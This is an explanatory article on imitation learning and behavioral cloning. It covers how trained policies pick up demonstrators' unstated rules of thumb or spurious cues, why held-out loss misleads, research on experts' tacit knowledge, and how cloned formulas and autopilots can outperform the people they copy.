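# When imitation learning inherits demonstrators' unstated rules of thumb

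## What is an unstated rule of thumb, and how does it get into a trained policy?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a skill from recordings of a demonstrator who already has it, usually a person but sometimes another program. Training produces a policy, a function that takes in what the system observes (such as a camera image and the angles of a robot's joints) and outputs an action. Widrow and Smith were already using imitation learning in 1964, according to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), and by the late 1980s a system named ALVINN was turning camera images into steering commands. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists later uses in robotics, video games, medical treatment decisions and text generation.

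People use demonstrations when a task is easier to do than to specify. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert can often show a robot the desired behavior more easily or safely than a programmer can write it down, express it as a cost to minimize, or let the robot find it by trial and error. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of knowing how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But if nobody wrote the method down before the demonstrations were recorded, there is no description to check the trained policy against.

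Much of that unwritten method consists of rules of thumb, which psychologists call heuristics. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines them as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. Ignoring information saves effort, but it also means that a rule of thumb gives the right action in most but not all of the cases a person usually meets. A rule is unstated when the demonstrator follows it without telling anyone, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention or because they have never noticed it.

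### Behavioral cloning

The most direct way to get a policy from recordings is behavioral cloning, which treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem. In the usual set-up, which Santana (2025) describes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a person steers the robot by remote control. At each time step, the computer stores the observation and the action the person chose, but nothing about how the person chose it. Training then splits the recordings into single pairs, shuffles them, and adjusts the policy's parameters until the policy predicts the action from the observation.

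The quantity that training drives down is the loss. Take a policy that gives every possible action a probability, and ask how probable the recorded actions would be if the policy had been choosing them. If the pairs are independent of one another, the answer is a product of probabilities, one for each pair. (Successive moments of one recording are not really independent, as Santana admits; the assumption keeps the sums manageable.) A logarithm turns the product into a sum, a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum, and the average over all *M* pairs is the negative log-likelihood:

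$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid o_j)$$

Here $o_j$ is an observation, $a_j$ is what the demonstrator did on seeing it, and $\pi_\theta(a_j \mid o_j)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that action. A probability of 0.99 for the demonstrator's action adds 0.01 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, a common loss is the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one. Some recent robot policies train on less direct objectives, but the target is still what the demonstrator did.

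The formula has no term for success at the task, such as whether the cup stayed in the gripper or the car stayed in its lane. Any feature of the observation that helps predict the demonstrator's action lowers the loss, including features the demonstrator never looked at and features irrelevant to doing the job well. The loss also treats the demonstrator's mistakes the same as every other action. Santana notes that behavioral cloning assumes an expert who acts optimally, while real experts overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, so even a perfect copy can perform badly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis regard this as part of the design, since an imitation learner is meant to replicate the expert and is not normally expected to find better strategies. They also list newer methods that try to correct for an imperfect expert.

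Engineers have two ways of checking a trained policy. The easier way is to keep some recordings out of training and measure how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions in them. This measure, called the held-out imitation score, catches a policy that has merely memorized its training examples. The harder way is a rollout, a run in which the policy acts for itself and each action changes what it observes next. A slightly crooked grasp produces a view of the cup that never appeared in the demonstrations, which makes the next action a little worse, and the errors can compound. Gao and colleagues therefore warn that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, and that developers need full rollouts as well.

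### A worker, a thousand parcels and two marks

An invented example shows how much the held-out score leaves open. A worker sorts 1,000 parcels, 200 of them fragile. She handles double-taped parcels gently, because people who send breakable things tend to tape the box twice. Double tape is on 190 of the fragile parcels and 40 of the 800 sturdy ones, so she handles 230 parcels gently, including 40 that don't need it, and sends ten fragile ones down the chute with the rest. It is a good rule of thumb, and she has never mentioned it to anybody.

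A camera films every parcel and a computer logs how she handles it. The same 230 parcels also happen to carry a red supplier logo, which she ignores. The company clones her behavior from most of the recordings and keeps the rest for testing.

Training could produce a policy that responds to the tape or one that responds to the logo. The two are indistinguishable on the recordings because the tape and logo coincide in both the training and held-out parts. Either policy predicts every one of the worker's actions, can bring its loss as close to zero as one likes, and scores 100% on the held-out part.

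A third policy might recognize fragility itself and handle exactly the 200 fragile parcels gently. It would do the job perfectly but disagree with the worker on 50 parcels: the ten fragile ones she missed and the 40 sturdy ones she handled gently. Its imitation score would be about 95%. Its loss would be worse too. The worker treats 95% of the fragile parcels gently and 95% of the sturdy ones normally, so a policy that goes by fragility alone does best by giving her usual action a probability of 0.95, for an average loss of 0.20 per parcel. Training pushes a policy away from the right criterion and toward the rule of thumb, because the rule of thumb better predicts what the worker does.

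Then the company opens a second site, which handles parcels from different senders. Again 200 parcels are fragile. Of these, 100 have double tape and none have the red logo.

| What the policy responds to | Agreement with the worker, first site | Fragile parcels protected, first site | Fragile parcels protected, second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tape | 100% | 190 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Red logo | 100% | 190 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
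| Fragility itself | 95% | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The tape policy has an *inherited rule*, a rule of thumb that the demonstrator used and the policy copied. It fails on the same parcels the worker would fail on if she stuck to her habit. The logo policy relies on a *substituted cue*, a feature that coincides with the demonstrator's actions but that she did not use. Its failures have no counterpart in the worker's behavior. A careful interview might reveal the tape rule, but it could not reveal the logo cue, because the worker never used it.

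A third case, *hidden information*, arises when the demonstrator acts on something missing from the learner's observations, such as a sound that the camera does not pick up. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a human driver who judges that the car in front is slowing down from its tail light, which the learner cannot observe. Behavioral cloning can match the expert's performance when expert and learner have the same inputs, but when their inputs differ, a match is not guaranteed, however many recordings there are.

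Substituted cues also turn up on real robots. In one test in *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm had to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrations showed two ways of doing it, in equal numbers, but each was more common with one background color, and pulling the book straight out was more common with white. The demonstrators had presumably been looking at the books, but in front of a white background the trained policy often pulled the book straight out even when another book lay on top of it, and the upper book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of attempts, and in 84% after the researchers traced the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the training data.

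### What the held-out score can and cannot reveal

In the parcel case, only a parcel with one mark and not the other would distinguish the tape policy from the logo policy, and the first site never receives one. Ten times as many recordings from that site would not help, because they would contain the same coincidence. De Haan and colleagues make the general point that a policy can rely on features that merely accompany the expert's actions and still do well on held-out pairs, since the features accompany the actions there too. The problem appears in operation, when the policy chooses the actions. Their example is a car that brakes because its dashboard brake light is on.

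Hidden information is also hard to detect from the score. The score stays high if something visible coincides with what the demonstrator heard or remembered. Otherwise it drops, but it would drop in the same way for a tired demonstrator who treats identical parcels differently. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a user study of people steering a robot hand, describes this ambiguity from the operator's side. Operators act on cues on their display, and when the policy's observations lack those cues, demonstrations that were consistent for the operator can look inconsistent in the policy's training data.

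A policy's error on held-out demonstrations can be a poor guide to its performance on a robot. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of one task, picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket, and compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 rollouts on a real arm. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. This mismatch is partly due to the measurement, because Cowling scored some policies over longer stretches of predicted movement than others, and errors grow with the length of the stretch. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had nearly equal errors after training on 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11), and they succeeded in 38% and 73% of their rollouts.

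The most common failure in the experiment was that the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved, though only after a pause. When Cowling cut that pause from the training recordings, the worst-performing kind of policy went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Nothing in the held-out figures predicted this improvement. It seems the policy had learned the demonstrator's pause without learning what ended it.

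Cowling found that, within each kind of policy, more demonstrations brought lower held-out error and more success. But the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and among policies trained on the same demonstrations it did not predict success at all. The error showed that a policy had learned something, but not what it had learned.

### Why the policy gets the rule without its exceptions

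On her first morning at the second site, the worker would do no better than the tape policy. If she followed her rule, she would protect 100 of the 200 fragile parcels. She would probably drop the rule soon after broken goods began to come back.

Research on the recognition heuristic provides evidence of this flexibility. People using this rule of thumb to compare two things, only one of which they have heard of, assume that the familiar one is bigger, richer or more successful. For pairs of Swiss cities, the rule is right 86% of the time about population but only 51% of the time about distance from the center of Switzerland, hardly better than chance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, report a test by Pohl in which 89% of people's judgments followed the rule for population and only 54% for distance. They conclude that people apply the rule by default and suspend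 it where familiarity seems to be a poor guide. Some people suspend it on a mere suspicion. When asked whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more inhabitants, some listeners outside the United States answered Milwaukee, a city they had never heard of, because they took it for a trick question.

Suppose someone had recorded only the population questions and trained a policy to copy people's answers. The policy would learn to pick the familiar city, which is a good rule for those questions, but it would keep doing so when asked about distance. The people knew when the rule applied, but the data contain none of that judgment.

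Human flexibility also has limits. When Pohl chose pairs of mountains so that familiarity was almost useless for comparing them, people kept following the rule, apparently because nothing warned them that the selection was odd. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, reanalyzed an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer in which participants repeatedly picked the most profitable of three company shares. In one version, going by the single best clue that told the shares apart worked better, and in the other, weighing all the clues did. After 80 decisions, half of the participants switched to the version they hadn't seen. Of those who now needed to weigh all the clues, only 27% were doing so by Rieskamp's classification, while 65% of those who now needed the single-clue strategy were using it.

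Rieskamp explains the sluggishness with a simple model of learning in which each strategy has a stock of expected success. A person picks a strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total stock, and each payoff adds to the stock of the strategy that earned it. After a long run of successes, a rule's share is so large that other rules are rarely tried. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* likewise describes people as judging whether a rule applies before they use it, but adds that habit can limit this adaptivity. A sorter who has used the tape rule successfully for years may well keep it longer than the breakages justify. She can still learn from those breakages, whereas the cloned policy can't after training is over, unless somebody collects new data and trains it again.

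Recordings of ordinary work rarely show a demonstrator dropping a rule of thumb, because the rule works in ordinary conditions. Even if a recording did capture the change, behavioral cloning might learn little from it. Suppose a worker handles parcels with single tape normally in 900 recordings, then changes her mind after seeing a pile of returned goods off camera and handles such parcels gently in the next 100. If nothing in the images distinguishes the two periods, the loss is lowest when the policy gives gentle handling a probability of 0.1 for every such parcel. If the policy then takes the most likely action, it handles all of them normally. If something in the images does distinguish the later period, such as the color of a new conveyor belt, the policy can associate gentle handling with the belt, using a substituted cue in place of the worker's reason.

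## How much of their own method can demonstrators put into words?

Before training anything, the parcel company could have asked the worker how she decides which parcels to handle gently. If she had mentioned the tape, an engineer could have compared her rule with the breakage records and found its gaps. How much such an interview reveals depends on how well people can describe what they do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell," and the knowledge people can't tell is now called tacit knowledge. Ide (2026) points out in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that written instructions don't fully replace it, because readers usually need some tacit knowledge to interpret them.

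### Giving the wrong reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects cases in which people confidently gave reasons that had little to do with what they did. In one of the studies, 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the pair they thought was the best quality. Almost four times as many people chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people were following a shopper's habit of looking at everything before choosing, which favors the last item. That habit is a reasonable rule of thumb in a shop, but these people apparently didn't know they were using it.

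An experiment Maier published in 1931 had a similar outcome. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. They typically tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds and used it as a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third credited the swinging cord. Some people had seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord before he set the cord swinging. The twirling helped nobody, but all of them said it had given them the idea and the swinging cord had played no part.

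Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly cause such behavior, much as a bystander would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file in which five details varied, including whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Women read the file, rated the applicant on four qualities, and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses did just as well (0.98). For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports were poor guides to the true effects (correlations of -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), but they still agreed closely with the outsiders' guesses.

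This makes interviewing a demonstrator less useful. If she gives the same account an outsider would, the engineer could have guessed it. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right about what influenced them when the influence is noticeable and plausible, and above all when their trade teaches the rule openly. They think a car mechanic can explain fairly well how he tells ignition trouble from carburetor trouble. They expect the least accurate reports when the influence is something like order, position or contrast with the previous case. So the parcel worker would probably mention the double tape, because it is a sensible reason, but she would probably never know if she also handled parcels more roughly after lifting a very heavy one.

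Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in their own evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. Wrong answers given seconds or minutes later don't prove that people could never do better, for instance with coaching or with questions at the moment of choice. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treated the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and their opponents Ericsson and Simon as typical of a polarized field. By 2006 Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but according to Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, nobody was running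 a research program that continued it.

### What surgeons leave out

Several teams have measured how much surgeons leave out when they explain a procedure by comparing what they say while teaching with what they say in a more searching interview. In this interview method, called cognitive task analysis, an analyst goes back over the task with the expert and asks what they were deciding at each point.

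Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons known as outstanding teachers while each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. From later interviews, the team compiled a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, such as how hard to push the instrument without causing harm. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps, explained how to perform only 26% to 50% of them, and described 25% to 43% of the decisions.

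Later studies of emergency procedures found gaps of similar size. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, a surgical opening of the airway through the front of the neck, left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a temporary shunt in a leg artery. Those who worked from memory alone left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

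The samples are tiny. The colonoscopy checklist contains only steps that a surgeon named when questioned, so the surgeons could put those steps into words but hadn't done so unprompted. The percentages therefore leave out any rule that no surgeon could report even under questioning. The cricothyrotomy study comes a little closer to measuring what questioning can't reach, because the team drew up its reference list with three other surgeons. Prompting raised the share of steps that the experts described from 44% to 66%. The missing third may include rules they couldn't articulate, but it may also include steps that these experts do differently or skip.

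The decisions that demonstrators leave out of their descriptions matter most for imitation learning. A camera records what the surgeon's hands did even if she doesn't mention it, but it doesn't record which alternatives she considered or what would have made her stop. Asking about these decisions also takes a long time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of one procedure took about 30 hours.

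### Comparing stated weights with actual ones

Researchers can avoid relying on the expert's word by working out the rule from the decisions. In *policy capturing*, a judge decides many cases that differ in a known set of cues, and the researcher fits a regression:

$$\hat{y}_i = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k x_{ik}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the value of cue $k$ in case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted judgment, and the weight $w_k$ measures how strongly the cue affects the judgment. If the cues and judgments are standardized, the weights can be compared with one another. The researcher fits the weights by minimizing the squared distance between predicted and actual judgments, which is behavioral cloning with a very simple policy whose parameters a person can read. The researcher then asks the judge how much each cue counted and compares the answers with the weights.

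In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues studied 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England, in 1993. On a computer, each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients described by 13 cues and marked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Right afterwards, the doctors rated how much each cue had influenced them. Thirty-four doctors gave usable ratings and 33 gave usable decisions.

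| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions showed a significant effect in that direction (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Patient wants the drug | 27 | 16 |

Of the 13 cues, the average doctor claimed to have used about ten, but the regressions detected only about four. Doctors who said they ignored a cue usually had, but their claims to have used one were unreliable. The shoppers had made the opposite mistake, denying a cue that did influence them. The doctors probably overclaimed because all their cues were on the screen and most were medically respectable, so it was natural to say they had used them. Evans and colleagues suspect that the doctors knew these risk factors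 mattered but found it too hard to weigh them all at once.

Some of the detected habits reflected more than medical risk. Eleven doctors were significantly less likely to treat smokers, even though smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Some doctors who penalized smokers explained that smoking would outweigh any benefit from the drug, others said that withholding it might push the patient to quit, and others asked why they should help someone unwilling to help themselves. A policy cloned from such a doctor's prescriptions would also be less likely to treat smokers, and the prescriptions would not show whether the doctor's reason was medical or moral.

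The regression may have missed small effects among the "unused" cues, because with 130 cases a weight has to reach very roughly 0.15 to count as significant. A weighted sum can also misdescribe a doctor who thinks in steps, for example by considering diabetes only when cholesterol is borderline. Still, Evans and colleagues could tell the influence of one cue from that of another because they generated the patients at random so that no two cues correlated strongly. An engineer working from ordinary recordings lacks this advantage, since cues in them often coincide, as the tape and the logo did on the parcels.

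Doctors are not unusual in this. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, and reported serious discrepancies between stated and actual weights in every study that allowed a comparison. Nisbett and Wilson found it more striking that nearly all these studies showed at least some agreement. They attributed this to training, since both professions are explicitly taught how to weigh the evidence, and proposed asking the judges what weights a colleague would use. If those answers predict a judge's decisions as well as the judge's own stated weights do, the stated weights show knowledge of what the profession teaches, not special insight into the judge's own thinking. In a student thesis on more everyday decisions, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between two foods and then rank nine attributes by importance. The top-ranked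 attribute matched the one inferred from the choices for only 12.9% of them, hardly more than the one in nine expected from random guessing. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine influences, so some of the mismatch is probably noise.

### Why a rule nobody can state still works

Relying on four cues out of 13 may not be bad medicine. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that ignoring information often does little harm and can even help, provided that the rule suits its surroundings. He often uses the example of catching a high ball. According to Gigerenzer, players use a rule called the gaze heuristic: they keep their eyes on the ball, run, and adjust their speed so that the angle at which they look up stays the same. This is much simpler than estimating the ball's speed, direction and spin, allowing for wind and air resistance, and computing where it will land.

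The geometry is short. Let $h$ be the ball's height above the player's eyes and $d$ the horizontal distance between player and ball. The angle of gaze $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{h}{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{h}{\tan\alpha}.$$

If the player keeps $\alpha$ constant, $d$ shrinks in proportion to $h$. A player who looks up at 45 degrees is 20 meters from the ball horizontally when it is 20 meters above eye level, 10 meters away when it is 10 meters above, and at the ball when it reaches eye level. The rule doesn't need to include wind or spin, because if a gust moves the ball, the angle changes and the player speeds up or slows down to restore it.

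Keeping the angle of gaze constant fails while the ball is still rising. Suppose the ball is 10 meters up and 20 meters away. When it reaches 15 meters up, a player who holds the angle constant has to be 30 meters away, which can mean backing away from a ball that is about to drop in front of them. For a rising ball, Gigerenzer describes a variant in which the player runs so that the ball appears to rise at a steady speed. A player who can't state the rule is unlikely to mention that it has two versions or say when to switch between them.

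The gaze heuristic works because a falling ball keeps falling. A different regularity probably protects the Plymouth doctors' patients. In real patients some risk factors occur together, so a doctor who looks at two or three of them also gets some of the information in the others. Evans and colleagues removed those correlations from their imaginary patients, which made a short rule look worse than it would with real ones.

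### Reading the method off the recordings

If experts can't describe their whole method, a record of their behavior may still contain it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could describe the method from such a record. They used 700 math-tutoring conversations with pupils in first to fifth grade. Each ends with a pupil's mistake and comes with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher. The team that assembled the conversations had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed their answers into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

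Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. A typical result was a list of eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and offering a corrective example. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write one list without seeing any conversations and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

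The researchers then tested each kind of guidance in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4o used the guidance to reply to the pupils' mistakes in 122 other conversations. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring math each read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

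| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: remaining gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Framework from expert interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's list, written without conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's list from 320 conversations | 0.716 | -0.088 |
| The same, with only three steps allowed | 0.623 | 0.463 |

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the list from the conversations than with the interview framework. The list also narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the framework did. Both differences are statistically significant. The negative gap in the table means that novices with the list scored slightly above the experts, but the margin of error, from -0.784 to 0.607, is too wide to conclude that they had caught up.

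Most of the gain was in tone. In the first experiment, the list raised the caring score by 0.448 points over the interview framework and the human-sounding score by 0.119. Usefulness rose by 0.170, but not significantly (p = 0.063). Among novices, the gap in caring narrowed by 0.818 points more with the list, and there was no significant difference in usefulness (p = 0.646). The wording of the two texts may explain this. In GPT-4o's list, the tutor is instructed to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while in the interview framework encouragement is one of many options. About 60% of the replies written with the list opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". The experiment therefore partly compared instructions with categories, and the difference might have been smaller if an interviewer had asked the same four tutors for instructions.

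Another comparison weakens the case that GPT-4o had uncovered something the experts couldn't say. Cho and colleagues replaced its list with general advice on correcting students, taken from two college websites. Overall, GPT-4o's replies scored about as well with either page as with the list. The list produced more useful replies than the web pages, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, so the conversations seem to have contributed something about teaching math. Replies based on the web pages scored as well or better on caring.

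GPT-4o wrote the list, wrote the replies in the first experiment and graded both experiments, so it may have favored its own style. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies. Their ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) and less well on usefulness (0.54), the quality that matters most to a pupil. The main results held when Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, did the scoring. They also largely held when Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed every step, but the list from the conversations was then no longer reliably better than one written without the conversations, perhaps because newer models have already learned from other texts how good tutors reply. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the result reversed, and the interview framework produced better replies than the model's own list.

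Cho and colleagues argue that GPT-4o learned the experts' decision patterns and didn't merely copy their style, because its replies were poor and erratic when it had seen only one to three conversations and became better and steadier when it had seen more. But a model that was picking up the experts' tone would probably improve with more examples too. The scores also measure how good the replies were, not whether the experts followed the eight steps. GPT-4o could have written a helpful list that fits the conversations but that none of the experts used.

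## Which of the demonstrators' errors survive copying?

A policy that imitates people can outperform them because it doesn't reproduce some of their mistakes. Psychologists noticed this through policy capturing, the regression method that Evans and colleagues later applied to the Plymouth doctors. During the 1960s, a few psychologists tried replacing the expert's judgments with the fitted formula's output.

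### Formulas that beat the clinicians they imitate

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged whether the same 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a separate regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared both the psychologists' ratings and the regressions' predictions with those diagnoses.

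The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average formula's 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

His explanation is that people "have their days". A bored, tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on Monday and on Friday, and this variation can only lower accuracy. A formula always gives the same profile the same rating. But it also loses any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as a telling combination of two scores. An equation from earlier research on judgment puts the gain and the loss side by side:

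$$r_{\text{person}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and $R_s$ how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums. $C$ measures how far the psychologist's departures from their own formula are in the right direction. Goldberg's averages were $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. The formula part of the psychologist's judgment contributes 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24, to their accuracy, and the departures contribute about 0.05. The formula alone scores 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. It gains 0.07 by being consistent but loses the 0.05 from the departures, because copying removed the psychologist's good exceptions along with the slips.

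Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), calls this procedure *bootstrapping* and reports the same result for several other tasks. He and others had explained the result by saying that the formula extracts the expert's policy from variable behavior. If so, the expert's weights should work better than random ones. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against.

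| Task | People | Formula fitted to each person | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic or neurotic (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
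| Value of an ellipse, from its size, shape and grayness | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The figures are correlations with the true outcome. Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from people, and equal weights did better in every task. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. Even if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80. The copies seem to have outperformed the experts mainly because they applied cues consistently and in the right direction, and much less because they preserved anything special about how the experts weighed them.

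Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that formulas fitted to experts' judgments predict better than the experts. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers averaged 74% correct, and the formulas fitted to their answers averaged about 72%. But some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas beat their loan officer. So whether a formula beats the expert it copies can depend on how the researcher codes the inputs.

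If judges share a misconception about some piece of information and weight it badly, a formula that simulates them will weight it badly too, because applying the same weights consistently does not correct them. Cronbach and Gleser pointed this out in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes.

### The clean-up effect

Engineers found the same kind of improvement when they began cloning people's control skills. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie reported it in 1990 for balancing a pole on a moving cart, and it became known as the clean-up effect. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) built an autopilot from logs of people flying a simulated plane.

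*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an experiment in which three people each flew the same seven-stage flight plan 30 times, from take-off to landing, producing about 90,000 recorded events. For each pilot, a program called C4.5 then built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, for each of four controls in each stage. One pilot's take-off tree for the elevator, the control that raises and lowers the nose, had only two questions. It left the elevator level if the nose was already high enough, and otherwise pulled up if the plane was moving.

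The logs contained many spurious actions, some caused by inconsistency and some made to correct for a moment's inattention. C4.5 can prune a decision tree by cutting off branches that rest on too few examples or don't improve its predictions. The researchers pruned more and more heavily until a tree could no longer fly the plane, then kept the smallest one that could. That tree flew the plane very smoothly, apparently because pruning had removed the spurious actions.

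Pruning removes what a pilot did rarely or erratically, but a habit that recurs on all 30 flights has enough examples to stay in the tree. The pilots had such habits. A pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle, which Bain and Sammut call the preferred method, or by repeatedly nudging the elevators. The researchers cloned each pilot separately because of differences like this, and a clone of someone who nudged the elevators would presumably nudge them too.

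Camacho and Brazdil (2001) measured the effect in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*. One of them flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16, and they compared how far he and his clones strayed from the target values.

| Average deviation from the target | Pilot | Clone built with C4.5 | Clone built with CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude (feet) | 21–22 | 34–36 | 14–15 |
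| Climb rate (feet per minute) | 194 | 94–95 | 104–105 |
| Bank angle (degrees) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The clone built with CART, another tree-learning program, was steadier than the pilot on all three measures, and the C4.5 clone was steadier on two. This was partly because Camacho and Brazdil trained these clones to make small corrections whenever the plane drifted from its target, instead of memorizing a control setting for each situation, an approach they had abandoned.

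The earlier clones were brittle. According to Bain and Sammut, a clone could fail entirely in situations outside its training data because it had rules for what to do but no representation of what the actions were for. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, found similar brittleness in pole balancing, flying, crane operation and electrical discharge machining. Clones had occasionally surpassed their demonstrators in all four, but researchers couldn't reliably get a working clone from a given set of recordings, and the clones that worked coped poorly with changes in the task.

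Good performance does not show that a clone has kept the demonstrator's method. In Bratko's experiment, a student who had learned to balance a simulated pole made a clone of himself from two of his recordings. The clone balanced the pole well, but it reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as he did.

### Taking a vote among many demonstrators

The psychologists' formulas and the autopilots each copied one person, but many current models learn from thousands or millions of people at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyze when such a model can outperform every one of them. Suppose that $k$ experts supply the training data and that each is equally likely to have supplied the action for any given situation $x$. If expert $i$ takes action $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$, the data follow the *mixture of experts*:

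$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

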